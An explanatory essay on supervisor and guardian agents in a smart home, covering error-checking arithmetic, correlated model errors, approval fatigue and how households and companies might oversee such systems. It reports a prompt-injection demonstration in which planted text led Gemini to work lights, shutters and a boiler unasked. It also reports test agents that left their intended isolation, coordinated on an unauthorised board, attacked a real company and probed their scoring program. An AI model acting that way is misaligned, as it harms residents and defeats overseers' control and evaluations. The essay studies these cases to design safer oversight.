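Later studies suggest that bringing agents together can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed discussions between agents, on subjects from medicine to finance. The discussions failed more often because agents left an error uncorrected or agreed on the wrong answer than because of isolated mistakes in the first round. Many of these failures appeared just after the agents first saw one another's responses. Sometimes one agent had the right answer and the others persuaded it to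 change. A supervisor that merges reports can also lose a correct minority answer if it goes with whatever most workers say. If the heating and energy programs in the flat both report that nobody is at home, such a supervisor would overrule the fall sensor, which correctly registers the grandmother in her chair.

Other work has found failures that the 14 types miss. *MAADBench* (2026) adds errors that spread from one agent to the next, and single agents that fall for a misleading distraction. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that 63% belonged to types not on the earlier list. These reports came from people building, connecting and maintaining agent systems, and the same tasks would probably cause most of the trouble in a home with a ten-year-old boiler.

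Whether the agents work for different companies matters too. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared a supervisor and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different people and keep their own information private. Some failures arise only in that situation, and others have to be judged differently. An agent that withholds information from a teammate has failed, but a supermarket's agent that withholds its pricing method from the flat's supervisor may be doing exactly what the supermarket wants. The household can't count that as a fault in the supermarket's agent, even though it makes the household's own supervisor less reliable.

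### The arithmetic of catching errors

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on the quality of the checks. Suppose an evening in the flat takes twelve steps, each of which goes right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the evening. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all twelve go right is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 88.6%. The household would have about 41 spoiled evenings a year.

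If a supervisor checks every step and corrects 80% of the errors, each step goes wrong only 0.2% of the time, and all twelve go right on 97.6% of evenings. But a supervisor that shares the workers' blind spots might catch only 30% of the errors. Each step then goes wrong 0.7% of the time, and all twelve go right on 91.9% of evenings.

Both results assume that the supervisor never damages a step that was already right. A real one sometimes will, perhaps by "correcting" a charging time because it has misread the calendar. If it catches a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *h* of the correct steps, the chance that a step ends up right is:

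**0.99 × (1 − h) + 0.01 × c**

| Supervisor | One step goes right | All twelve go right | Spoiled evenings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 88.6% | 41 |
| Catches 80% of errors | 99.8% | 97.6% | 9 |
| Catches 30% of errors | 99.3% | 91.9% | 30 |
| Catches 80% but spoils 0.5% of correct steps | 99.3% | 92.0% | 29 |

Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to one, so even a low rate of false corrections does a lot of damage. A good supervisor loses most of its benefit if it spoils one correct step in 200. The supervisor that catches 80% of errors does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 0.8% of correct steps. For the one that catches 30%, the limit is about 0.3%.

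The independence assumption also favors the supervisor. If the supervisor misreads one calendar entry, it may approve several wrong steps in a row because they are all consistent with one another. For the same number of errors, clustering spoils fewer evenings but causes more to go wrong on each.

Nobody knows the real values of *c* and *h* for a household. Kim and colleagues measured a 22.7% fall in factual errors, which is closer to the weaker supervisor's result than to the stronger one's, but they didn't design that study measure to show how many errors a supervisor catches.

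### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Whether a supervisor catches 80% of errors or 30% depends partly on how different its mistakes are from the workers'. There is good evidence that language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had more options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

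Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same basic design. Accurate models also shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. Using a supervisor from a different company than the workers should therefore help, but less than people might expect. When models graded other models, they overrated those weaker than themselves, because a grader that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct.

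A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed the correct answer because the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

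Some newer evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 to check agents' work against written lists of requirements. These checkers' mistakes overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. The overlap figures take the items that at least one of two checkers got wrong and give the share that both got wrong. Even unrelated checkers would overlap a little by chance. If each were wrong on 20% of items, both would be wrong on 4% and at least one on 36%, an overlap of 11%. So the three checkers may still share more errors than chance would produce, but a second one would catch many of the first one's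 mistakes. The type of work probably matters too, since comparing a result with a written list depends less on what a model has learned than answering a question about Colombian law does.

The worst choice is probably a supervisor built on the same model as its workers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, then judge wrong answers without knowing which model had produced them. Each model was more likely to accept a wrong answer when the answer was its own, even after adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing each error was. But for a company selling a home system, using one model for everything is the simplest way to build it.

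A supervisor can also become worse at its job without changing. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) kept the same checker while the model it checked got stronger, and the checker missed a larger share of the remaining errors. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they are subtler. The household would see fewer problems overall and might reasonably conclude that the checks were working well, even though they had become less useful.

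A weaker checker can still be useful. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), small models at first missed more errors in proofs than the leading models did. The researchers then gave them a set of instructions, each of which made the model grade differently. With these instructions, one small model found 137 of 140 errors and another found 90. The researchers had tuned the instructions for a third model, which may explain part of the gap. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, because everything needed to judge them is on the page. The supervisor in the flat has to judge whether a room is warm enough for a particular woman, and some of the information it needs may not be in any file.

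### An outage, planted text and an unsanctioned message board

In real systems, the central part can fail, and agents can bypass it. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted many online services for much of the day. Amazon's speakers stopped responding, its Ring doorbells and cameras went offline, and some owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds complained that the beds were stuck at the wrong temperature or in a raised position.

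Amazon later explained that the fault began in a background program that maintained the list of network addresses for one of its main databases. Amazon ran several copies of the program so that the work would continue if one failed. One copy checked that its plan for the list was the latest, but then ran so slowly that the check was out of date by the time it acted. It replaced a newer plan with its old one. A second copy, which was clearing away outdated plans, then deleted the old plan and left the database with no address. The software couldn't repair the damage by itself, so engineers had to.

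No supervisor agent was involved, and a language model wouldn't necessarily have done better or worse. But the outage shows that adding copies can create a new way to fail, because the copies affect one another. It also shows how many household devices depended on distant computers for functions that needed no outside information, such as cooling a bed. Eight Sleep responded by adding a way to control its beds without the internet.

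A supervisor running on a hub inside the flat would have kept working that day, though it could still fail for other reasons. The more important protection is that each device can do something sensible without the supervisor. The heat pump could keep to its last safe temperature, the lock could accept a physical key, and the fall alarm could call the carer directly. The household would lose the savings on electricity for an evening.

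In August 2025, security researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed how somebody could mislead a central AI system by planting text in ordinary content. Google's Gemini assistant read the planted text while helping its user, then turned off lights, opened shutters and switched on a boiler in a real flat, all without the user asking. The researchers had told Google months earlier. Google said it had added defences and had no evidence of criminals using the technique.

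This is a stronger argument against a central supervisor than the outage, because the supervisor's main advantage exposed the household to harm. The assistant could do damage because it both read material from outsiders and controlled the devices. A calendar program that can't control the boiler would have displayed the same text harmlessly. Saving information can make the problem last longer. Ding and colleagues warn that false information an agent saves during one ordinary interaction can affect its actions much later, when nobody is looking at the original message.

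Defences have improved since 2025, so the same demonstration may not work today. But a supervisor has to read messages from outsiders to be useful, and a language model receives their words in the same form as its owner's instructions. Limits enforced outside the model, such as a rule that no message can open the shutters at night without a person's approval, are safer because they don't depend on the model telling the two apart.

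In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

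This happened in a test, although the company the agents broke into was real. There were hundreds of highly capable agents, and their task was to attack computer systems. A charging agent with access to a price list and a switch has neither the skill nor the opportunity to do the same. The incident therefore provides almost no evidence about how often everyday systems, including those in the home, will conspire.

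It does show that designing agents to be isolated doesn't prove that they are. This matters even for ordinary household systems. A supervisor's log covers the messages that pass through the supervisor, but two devices from one manufacturer might also share data through that company's servers. The log would then be incomplete, though the reason could be innocent. The agents' apparent interest in the scoring program also matters, because a fixed check works less well once a capable worker has learned what it tests. People therefore can't assume that a check which worked on last year's agents will still work.

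### Guardian agents and the question of who checks the checker

A guardian agent seems a natural answer to these problems because it doesn't assign work, so it has no plan of its own to defend. In the flat, it could enforce the limit on the grandmother's room whether a dangerous command came from a mistaken plan, a planted message or a stolen password. It would help much less in an outage, because a guardian that can only warn and block can't restart the heating.

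How well a guardian works depends on how it makes decisions. *Maat* (2026) describes one that applies fixed rules to check work as it passes from one agent to another. It can confirm that a report contains every required item, that names and other details stay consistent between agents, and that an agent hasn't stalled. If the calendar gave the car's deadline as 7:00 and the charging agent received 17:00, it should catch the mismatch. Fixed rules don't share a language model's blind spots, and planted text can't persuade them to ignore a problem. But *Maat* matches its checks to the failure types of Cemri and colleagues only on paper, which shows which failures the checks are meant to catch but not how many they would stop. Fixed rules also can't judge anything nobody has written down, such as whether the grocery basket suits a woman who has just lost her appetite.

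The other kind of guardian uses a language model. It can handle the grocery basket, but it brings back the problem of shared errors, and different models err in different directions. In the study of checkers whose mistakes overlapped little, some accepted partial evidence as conclusive, while others invented requirements. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding work and often treated optional conditions as compulsory. A lenient guardian in the flat might take a warm hall as proof that the bedroom was warm. A strict one might block the heating plan because the carer hadn't confirmed her visit. As the arithmetic shows, a guardian that often blocks correct steps can easily do more harm than good.

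If a supervisor can be wrong, it seems to need its own supervisor, and so on without end. Adding supervisors does help when each catches different mistakes. In the illustrative evening of twelve steps, a second supervisor that independently caught 80% of what the first one missed would raise the success rate from 97.6% to 99.5%. But *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows mathematically that adding checkers with the same blind spots improves reliability only up to a limit.

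Suppose that no available model can detect half of the errors, and that each checker catches 80% of the other half. One checker brings the evening's chance of success to 93.0%, and a second raises it to 93.9%, but no number of additional checkers could raise it above 94.2%. A household that paid for five guardians from the same family of models would therefore get little more reliability than it would from one.

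The solution is to make each layer simpler than the one it checks, or give it different evidence. The flat's circuit breaker is one example, since it cuts the power when the current is too high, regardless of any program's assessment of the charger. It doesn't need a sophisticated supervisor because an electrician can test everything it does in a few minutes. A separate thermometer with an alarm would protect the grandmother in a similar way. It would measure her room directly, so the alarm would still sound in a cold room if the supervisor had wrongly classified it as warm and its guardian had passed the error.

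But simple devices can enforce only simple limits. For anything that needs judgement, the last check has to be a person or a tested model. Made-up errors are a poor test, because a checker may be excellent at finding them and still miss the errors its own workers tend to make. The analysis of stacked checkers therefore recommends testing each one on real mistakes made by the agents it will check. Updating any agent can change how the whole group behaves, so the tests also need repeating after each update. A family won't do this, but the company that sells the guardian could. It would need real failures from homes like the flat, including failures on evenings when the log showed everything going to plan.

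## How can people oversee systems they are not watching?

Background systems are useful because nobody has to attend to them, but overseeing them takes attention. *Human oversight* means a person's actual ability to understand, watch, correct and stop a system. A household has to check some decisions to have any oversight, but checking all of them would take many hours a week. Escalation is meant to solve this by having the supervisor pass on only the few decisions that need a person's judgement. How well it works depends on which decisions the supervisor passes on.

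### Eight questions a day

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the flat's eight systems each make 50 decisions a day that change something, such as starting the charger or ordering milk, for a total of 400. If the supervisor escalates 2% of them, the adults get eight interruptions a day. At 20%, they get 80, or one every 12 minutes of a 16-hour day.

Suppose also that one decision in 1,000 is wrong. The systems in the flat then make a wrong decision every two and a half days. But if the supervisor picks its eight questions without considering which decisions are likely to be wrong, the adults see a wrong decision only about once every 125 days.

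| Decisions the supervisor escalates | Questions a day | Questions for each wrong decision shown | Adults see a wrong decision every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, picked without regard to error | 8 | 1,000 | 125 days |
| 20%, picked without regard to error | 80 | 1,000 | 12.5 days |
| 2%, including half of the wrong ones | 8 | 40 | 5 days |
| 2%, including 80% of the wrong ones | 8 | 25 | 3 days |

Asking ten times as many questions gives the adults ten times as many chances to catch a mistake, but they would get 25 times as many, for no extra trouble, if the number of questions stayed at eight and those eight were chosen well enough to include half of the wrong decisions.

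Even if the supervisor selected well enough to escalate every wrong decision, 19 of every 20 questions would still be about a correct decision. The adults would rightly learn that the answer is nearly always yes. This encourages *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong.

### An operator with nothing to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including the job of taking over when the automation fails. Better automation makes the remaining human work more important and leaves people less prepared for it. A practised operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. After months of only monitoring, the same operator may overshoot and make the process oscillate. The operator will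 probably also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, they can't check those decisions as they happen, however hard they try. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

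Her operators were trained, paid and in the room. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An adult who opens the heating app on a train after ignoring it for three weeks has none of that background. The flat is less risky than a chemical plant, however, because rooms cool over hours and people have time to correct most household mistakes.

### Nineteen households and a thermostat

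*Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) is an early study of how people live with a learning device at home. They interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought the Nest thermostat, and ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks. The Nest built a heating and cooling schedule from its owners' adjustments, and it switched to an energy-saving temperature if its motion sensor detected nobody for about two hours.

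One man in Yang and Newman's study of the Nest thermostat turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat. The thermostat treated this as a new routine and repeated it. In February 2012 he told the researchers that the device worked well, but by August he was thinking of removing it. Other participants couldn't tell what the Nest was learning or how it used what it had learned. It had poor *intelligibility*, the extent to which a system lets people find out what it senses, what it did and why. Yang and Newman proposed "exception flagging", which would let people mark a change as temporary, and argued that devices should help people understand them during ordinary use.

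These people were better placed than most to oversee a thermostat. They tended to be technically skilled, and 18 of the 19 main users were men, most of whom had chosen the device themselves. The grandmother in the flat would be worse placed. If she sat still in her room, out of range of a sensor in the hall, a Nest of that period might have treated the flat as empty.

The features people liked in the Nest made them pay more attention. They could check the temperature from a phone and see when the system had run. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer to avoid changing it, but she readily adjusted the Nest. In *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) interviewed people from nine of the households again after they had owned the Nest for 12 to 21 months. But by then the households were using it less and had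 settled into habits that missed chances to save energy.

A language model could handle the daughter's visit much better if someone mentioned it or put it in the calendar, but it would do less about fading interest. Even when a resident does override the system, the reason may be unclear. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, a 2026 review of research on home heating, ventilation and cooling, notes that someone who turns up the heating may be ill, expecting guests or puzzled by the system, while a log records only the change. The review also warns that when only some residents have the app, a household can split into people who control the system and people who live with the results. The grandmother may therefore never override the heating simply because she can't.

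### How often people say no

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

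Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm to find out how carefully people read permission requests. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve.

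This result suited Anthropic, which was making auto mode the default. The testers had no work of their own at risk, and programmers guarding their own files might well do better. But the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Using both checks together would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

No household has run the same test. If the adults in the flat caught 13.6% of the wrong decisions shown to them, they would catch one about every 23 days with the best supervisor in the table and one every two and a half years with the worst. Asking them more questions would tire them. If asking ten times as many questions, or 80 a day, cut their catch rate from 17% to 5%, they would catch only about three times as many wrong decisions.

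Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more encouraging. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had switched from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when it went wrong. This is plausible, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

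But this finding may not carry over to background systems. A programmer can interrupt because the work appears on a screen in front of them. The adults in the flat are at work, asleep or making dinner when the supervisor acts, so they can't develop the same instinct for when to stop it.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer." People who hand work to agents get less practice at looking for evidence, doubting a fluent answer and doing the task themselves. They also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. As the agent improves, they have fewer occasions to use the skills they will need when it fails.

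Training could reinforce the decline. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that a model did well. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the next model may produce more of them without any developer intending it, whether or not the work behind them is better. In the flat, a supervisor that learned from the adults' answers might get better at writing messages they tapped through than at choosing which ones to send.

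The paper's evidence supports a narrower claim than its slogan. Some of it concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as essay writers whose brain activity showed reduced connectivity, rather than people who had supervised agents for months. Other evidence comes from developers' descriptions of their own flagging attention. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt more often, which doesn't fit a simple story of decline, although it doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

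Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. The first is that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that its user is expected to authorise. The other is that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This second reason seems stronger, because a family might learn one supervisor's weaknesses over a winter, then have to start again after an update.

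The adults in the flat could lose ordinary knowledge of their home, though they never had an operator's skills. They may no longer know how long the flat takes to warm up, how much heating costs on a cold evening or how warm the grandmother likes her room. Without that knowledge, a reading of 19 degrees in her bedroom may not strike them as odd.

### What to ask, and what silence means

In Harrison Chase's pattern for ambient agents, people don't have to watch all the time because the agent notifies them, asks them questions or submits actions for their review. In Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a recorded talk, he stresses that "ambient does not mean fully autonomous." He would let people edit a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. They could also return to an earlier step, change something and let the agent continue from there, which he calls "time travel". An "agent inbox" would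 collect everything that needs an answer.

The pattern works best when the agent can detect its own uncertainty. A supervisor that has misread the calendar may be confident in the plan it built on the mistake, and so not ask about it. Models do seem able to detect some of their uncertainty. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but cautioned that it may not have been stopping at the right moments. The flat should therefore also have fixed triggers that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as a room falling below a set temperature or a payment to a new shop.

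Chase's software can pause an agent for a second, an hour or a day until somebody answers. That suits a draft email, but the flat keeps cooling while a question about the heating goes unanswered. Every household question therefore needs a default action for when nobody replies. Since the adults will miss many of the questions, the defaults may settle more of them than the adults do. A sensible default is whatever does the least harm if it is wrong, such as keeping the heating on or not placing an order.

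The supervisor could also ask about plans instead of single actions. Programmers were 13 times as likely to reject a plan as a single command, so a household might think more carefully about one plan for the week than about 56 separate questions. Some of those rejections probably reflected preferences rather than mistakes in the plan, but a household has good reason to express its preferences too.

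Chase sees another benefit in these exchanges, which is that an agent can learn from people's answers. But this learning is also how the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear would begin. A careless yes will count as much as a considered one unless the supervisor can tell them apart.

### Rules beforehand, inspection afterwards

Another approach moves most of the human work to before and after the agent acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, start from a dilemma. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, while reviewing only its overall results may reveal a harm too late. They propose that the person responsible for an agent should first write a "normative agenda". It would set out:

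- what the agent is for, and which purpose takes priority in a conflict;
- what it may and may not do;
- which values and commitments should guide it when the rules don't settle a case;
- when it must hand a decision back to a person.

The person would then inspect what the agent had done and revise the agenda. Baum and colleagues say this arguably fits the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires.

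In one example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason. Most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about mentoring and would reject this pattern, but she couldn't have seen it in any single decision.

The flat could develop a similar pattern. Suppose the grandmother's room is allowed to fall to 20 degrees, and the supervisor makes its savings there because she never touches the controls. The room never gets colder than the limit, but over a winter the oldest person in the flat has the coldest room. Someone approving each evening's plan wouldn't notice this, but they would see it in seconds on a chart of average temperatures by room.

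Limits also need no attention while they are working. Their main weakness is that somebody has to think of them. Baum and colleagues expect people to start from the duties attached to their roles and add to the agenda as inspection reveals omissions, rather than produce a complete list. A research leader might do this, but many families would keep the factory settings, so the manufacturer would write most of the agenda. The software around the agent also has to enforce the agenda.

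The paper also holds that whoever sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is reasonable for a researcher who wrote her own rules, but harsher on an adult who clicked "accept" on a comfort formula that no one had explained. The paper is a philosophical argument, not a trial, so it provides no evidence of how often people would do the inspections.

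### Undoing, waiting and spot checks

Reversible actions need less advance approval, because people can correct them later. Anthropic estimated in its study of agents' autonomy that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, there would be about three irreversible decisions a day in the flat, few enough for the adults to consider each one properly. But Claude itself classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy.

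Undoing a decision can also mean undoing everything that followed from it. Suppose the supervisor wrongly concludes that the grandmother has moved out. It turns down her heating, removes her food from the grocery order and cancels the carer's door code. Turning the heating back up reverses only one of these changes. Rollback restores an earlier state along with whatever depended on it. Ding and colleagues call it the rarest of the capabilities for managing an agent's stored information over its lifetime. They also warn that rollback gives attackers a new route. An attacker who could restore last month's settings might bring back a door code the family had cancelled.

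A delay is simpler. If the supervisor announces a grocery order two hours before placing it, the adults can stop it but don't have to approve it. This saves them attention when the order is right, but a wrong order still goes through unless somebody reads the message in time. A delay is no use for a fall alarm, which has to go out immediately.

Checking random decisions afterwards also does little for a single household. If the adults reviewed 20 a week, they would find a wrong one about every 50 weeks, while the flat produced nearly three wrong ones a week. If a company with 100,000 similar homes checked one random decision a week from each, with the families' permission, its sample would include about 100 wrong ones each week. The household would do better to look for patterns, for example in the chart of room temperatures, and leave random sampling to an organisation that can combine data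 from many homes.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers compare an agent's summary with the raw record of its actions, and that organisations plant known errors, called canaries, to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Bainbridge had warned that making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert would destroy their trust in it. The two positions are compatible if the error appears only on the screen, as in Anthropic's experiment, where approving the dangerous command did not run it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that testing people this way is also a kind of surveillance. It might be acceptable for a paid reviewer, but few couples would want software to score how carefully each of them reads messages about the heating.

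### Making people think first

Deliberate friction slows approval to make it more thoughtful. Mitchell and colleagues describe systems that ask people for their own answer before showing the agent's recommendation, or that ask what assumption an approval rests on. In the flat, the supervisor could ask an adult how warm the grandmother's room should be tonight before it proposes 19 degrees. An adult who has just answered "21" is more likely to notice that the proposal is different.

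Asking people fewer questions and having them spend longer on each need not take more time overall. Eight questions at 100 seconds each take about 13 minutes a day, the same as 80 questions at ten seconds each. But people may dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance, and a company that sells convenience has little reason to annoy its customers. They also suggest that guardian agents could watch for signs of failing attention, which might limit friction to the moments when people need it.

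In the flat, the best place for an extra check is probably before a change to the rules. Removing the minimum temperature in the grandmother's room, for example, affects every later evening. A family should be willing to spend a minute on that decision, even if it approves the milk order without looking.

### A switch by the front door

A physical off switch lets the household stop the supervisor without understanding what has gone wrong. The switch should cut off the supervisor's commands but leave the power on. People could then work the lights, lock and heating with wall switches, a key and a dial, as they should be able to in an outage. The grandmother and the carer could reach the switch, unlike a setting on an adult's phone.

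If the rule that keeps the grandmother's room at 20 degrees exists only in the supervisor, switching off the supervisor also removes her protection. The thermostat should store that minimum itself. The off switch must also suspend automations that the supervisor has saved on a platform such as Google Home, because those can keep running without it. It should not disable the fall alarm or the circuit breaker. Bainbridge argued that when a failure leaves people only seconds to act, the response has to be automatic and reliable. She also argued that if designers can't achieve this and a failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the system.

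Somebody also has to know when to use the switch. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof that people have effective control. Bainbridge observed that automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Suppose the heat pump is slowly failing and the supervisor runs it a little longer each week. The rooms stay warm, so the family notices nothing until the pump can no longer keep up, and by then switching to the dial won't help. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously." A good supervisor would report that the pump needed twice as long as last month to heat the same rooms.

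Practice would help with the rest. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift. The family could run the flat by hand for one evening a month, and might find that nobody knows where the door key is. This would also preserve some of the everyday knowledge that automation lets people forget. Yang and Newman discuss the Adaptive House, an earlier project in which the researcher Michael Mozer automated his own home. He concluded that such homes need to teach residents how the automation works, so that people can act sensibly when it partly or completely fails.

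The monthly test could also help the family decide how much to delegate. Zhu and Cai propose giving agents more authority only when there is evidence that the system can detect failures and recover safely. The family might start with the lights, add the car charger once the switch had worked a few times, and leave the grandmother's heating until last.

### Nobody watches the tap water either

Supporters of background AI can reply that people already depend on infrastructure they never watch, drinking tap water without visiting the treatment works and riding in lifts without checking the brakes. Inspectors, engineers and technical standards make this reasonable. On this view, asking families to oversee a heating supervisor is as odd as asking them to test their own water.

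Oversight doesn't have to come from the user, because trained people watch infrastructure on everyone else's behalf. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" opens with a similar observation by other researchers, that even highly automated power networks need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them.

The comparison works well for requirements that are easy to measure and the same in every home. A standard could require the heating to work with the supervisor switched off, the thermostat to enforce its own minimum temperature, and the log to match the commands that devices received. An inspector could test all of this without knowing anything about the family. These standards would help most households more than another approval screen would, because they would still work when nobody was paying attention.

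The comparison with water and lifts is much weaker for judgements. Clean water is clean for everyone, but a room at 19 degrees may suit two healthy adults and be wrong for the grandmother. No general standard can settle whether a particular message was important enough to interrupt dinner. Updates also weaken the comparison, because a lift mostly works the same way after an inspection as during it, while a supervisor agent may behave differently after an update.

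Paid reviewers could handle some of these judgements, as Kaiser Permanente's off-site nurses do when they screen alerts about hospital patients, but this would be expensive. At 100 seconds per question, one person could answer 288 in an eight-hour shift. That would cover only 36 homes if each sent eight questions a day, or about 2,000 if each sent one a week. The reviewers would still need to know when the grandmother sleeps, how warm she likes her room and when the carer comes, so the family would have to share much of its private life with strangers.

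## Whose interests does the supervisor serve?

A supervisor agent makes decisions for several people and organisations at once, and they don't all want the same thing. In the invented flat, one adult holds the account, pays the bills and can change the settings. The other adult and the grandmother live with the agent's decisions. The carer's interests count too, although she is only a bystander.

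Organisations outside the flat have interests in it too, including the company that owns the control layer, which Shivam also calls the "permission layer". A utility may pay the household to use less electricity at busy times. A landlord may want the rooms warm enough to prevent mould, an insurer may want the camera left on, and the agency that employs the carer may ask for the lock's record of her arrivals.

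### One evening with five endings

On the first evening described in the flat, electricity costs 0.90 euros a kilowatt-hour from five to nine, instead of the usual 0.30. Suppose the adult on the night shift needs 14 kilowatt-hours in the car by ten. That takes two hours of charging, and only one hour fits after nine. Running the 2-kilowatt heat pump at half power until nine would let the flat cool from 21 to 19 °C, and nobody has set a minimum temperature.

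In each row below, the supervisor first does what one party wants, then arranges everything else as cheaply as it can. The cost is what the household pays above the ordinary price.

| Whose wish comes first | Charge added by ten | Grandmother's room | Extra cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder, who wants the lowest bill | 7 kWh | 19 °C | 2.40 |
| Adult on the night shift | 14 kWh | 19 °C | 6.60 |
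| Grandmother | 7 kWh | 21 °C | 4.80 |
| Night-shift adult and grandmother together | 14 kWh | 21 °C | 9.00 |
| Utility, which wants low demand until nine | 7 kWh | 19 °C | 2.40, less any reward |

The result is the same whether the account holder or the utility ordered it. But if the account holder ordered it and notices at seven that the grandmother is cold, they can turn the heating up, which a contract with the utility might not allow.

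A fixed ranking of people would work badly, because whoever came first would win on every subject. It seems better to rank claims by subject, so the grandmother has the strongest say over her own bedroom and the account holder over savings elsewhere. Keeping her warm costs 2.40 euros more than the cheapest plan, and getting the other adult to work costs 4.20. A family can discuss those sums sensibly if somebody shows them the figures.

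### Utilities and other people's thermostats

The best-documented conflicts of this kind involve American utilities that adjust their customers' air conditioning. Originally, the utility controlled a relay on the outdoor unit. According to slides by NREL, a US government energy laboratory, homeowners couldn't override it and might not understand why the house was too warm. With a smart thermostat, the utility can raise the target temperature by a few degrees, and the resident can usually lower it again.

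In June 2021, while the Texas grid operator was asking people to save power, some residents found that their thermostats had been turned up without their doing it. KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) describes a family in Galveston whose home became uncomfortably hot. Karen Rogers learned why only when she found a "saving event" in the thermostat's activity log. The event was part of Smart Savers Texas, a programme run by the software company EnergyHub. CenterPoint Energy, a local utility, told the station that its own event on 16 June, from 2 to 5 p.m., was one of the tests it runs twice a year.

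The television host Tucker Carlson claimed that Texas power companies turned up customers' smart thermostats without permission. Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, rated the claim false. Customers had signed up through an app and agreed to increases of up to 4 °F (about 2 °C), two to ten times a summer. In return, each increase entered them in a draw for $5,000 towards their energy bills. They could opt out of a single increase or leave the programme. But one Houston family, whose thermostat had come with a home-security package, didn't know it was in the programme and woke up sweating. Mulder is right that somebody had agreed, but one person's agreement in an app affected everyone in the house.

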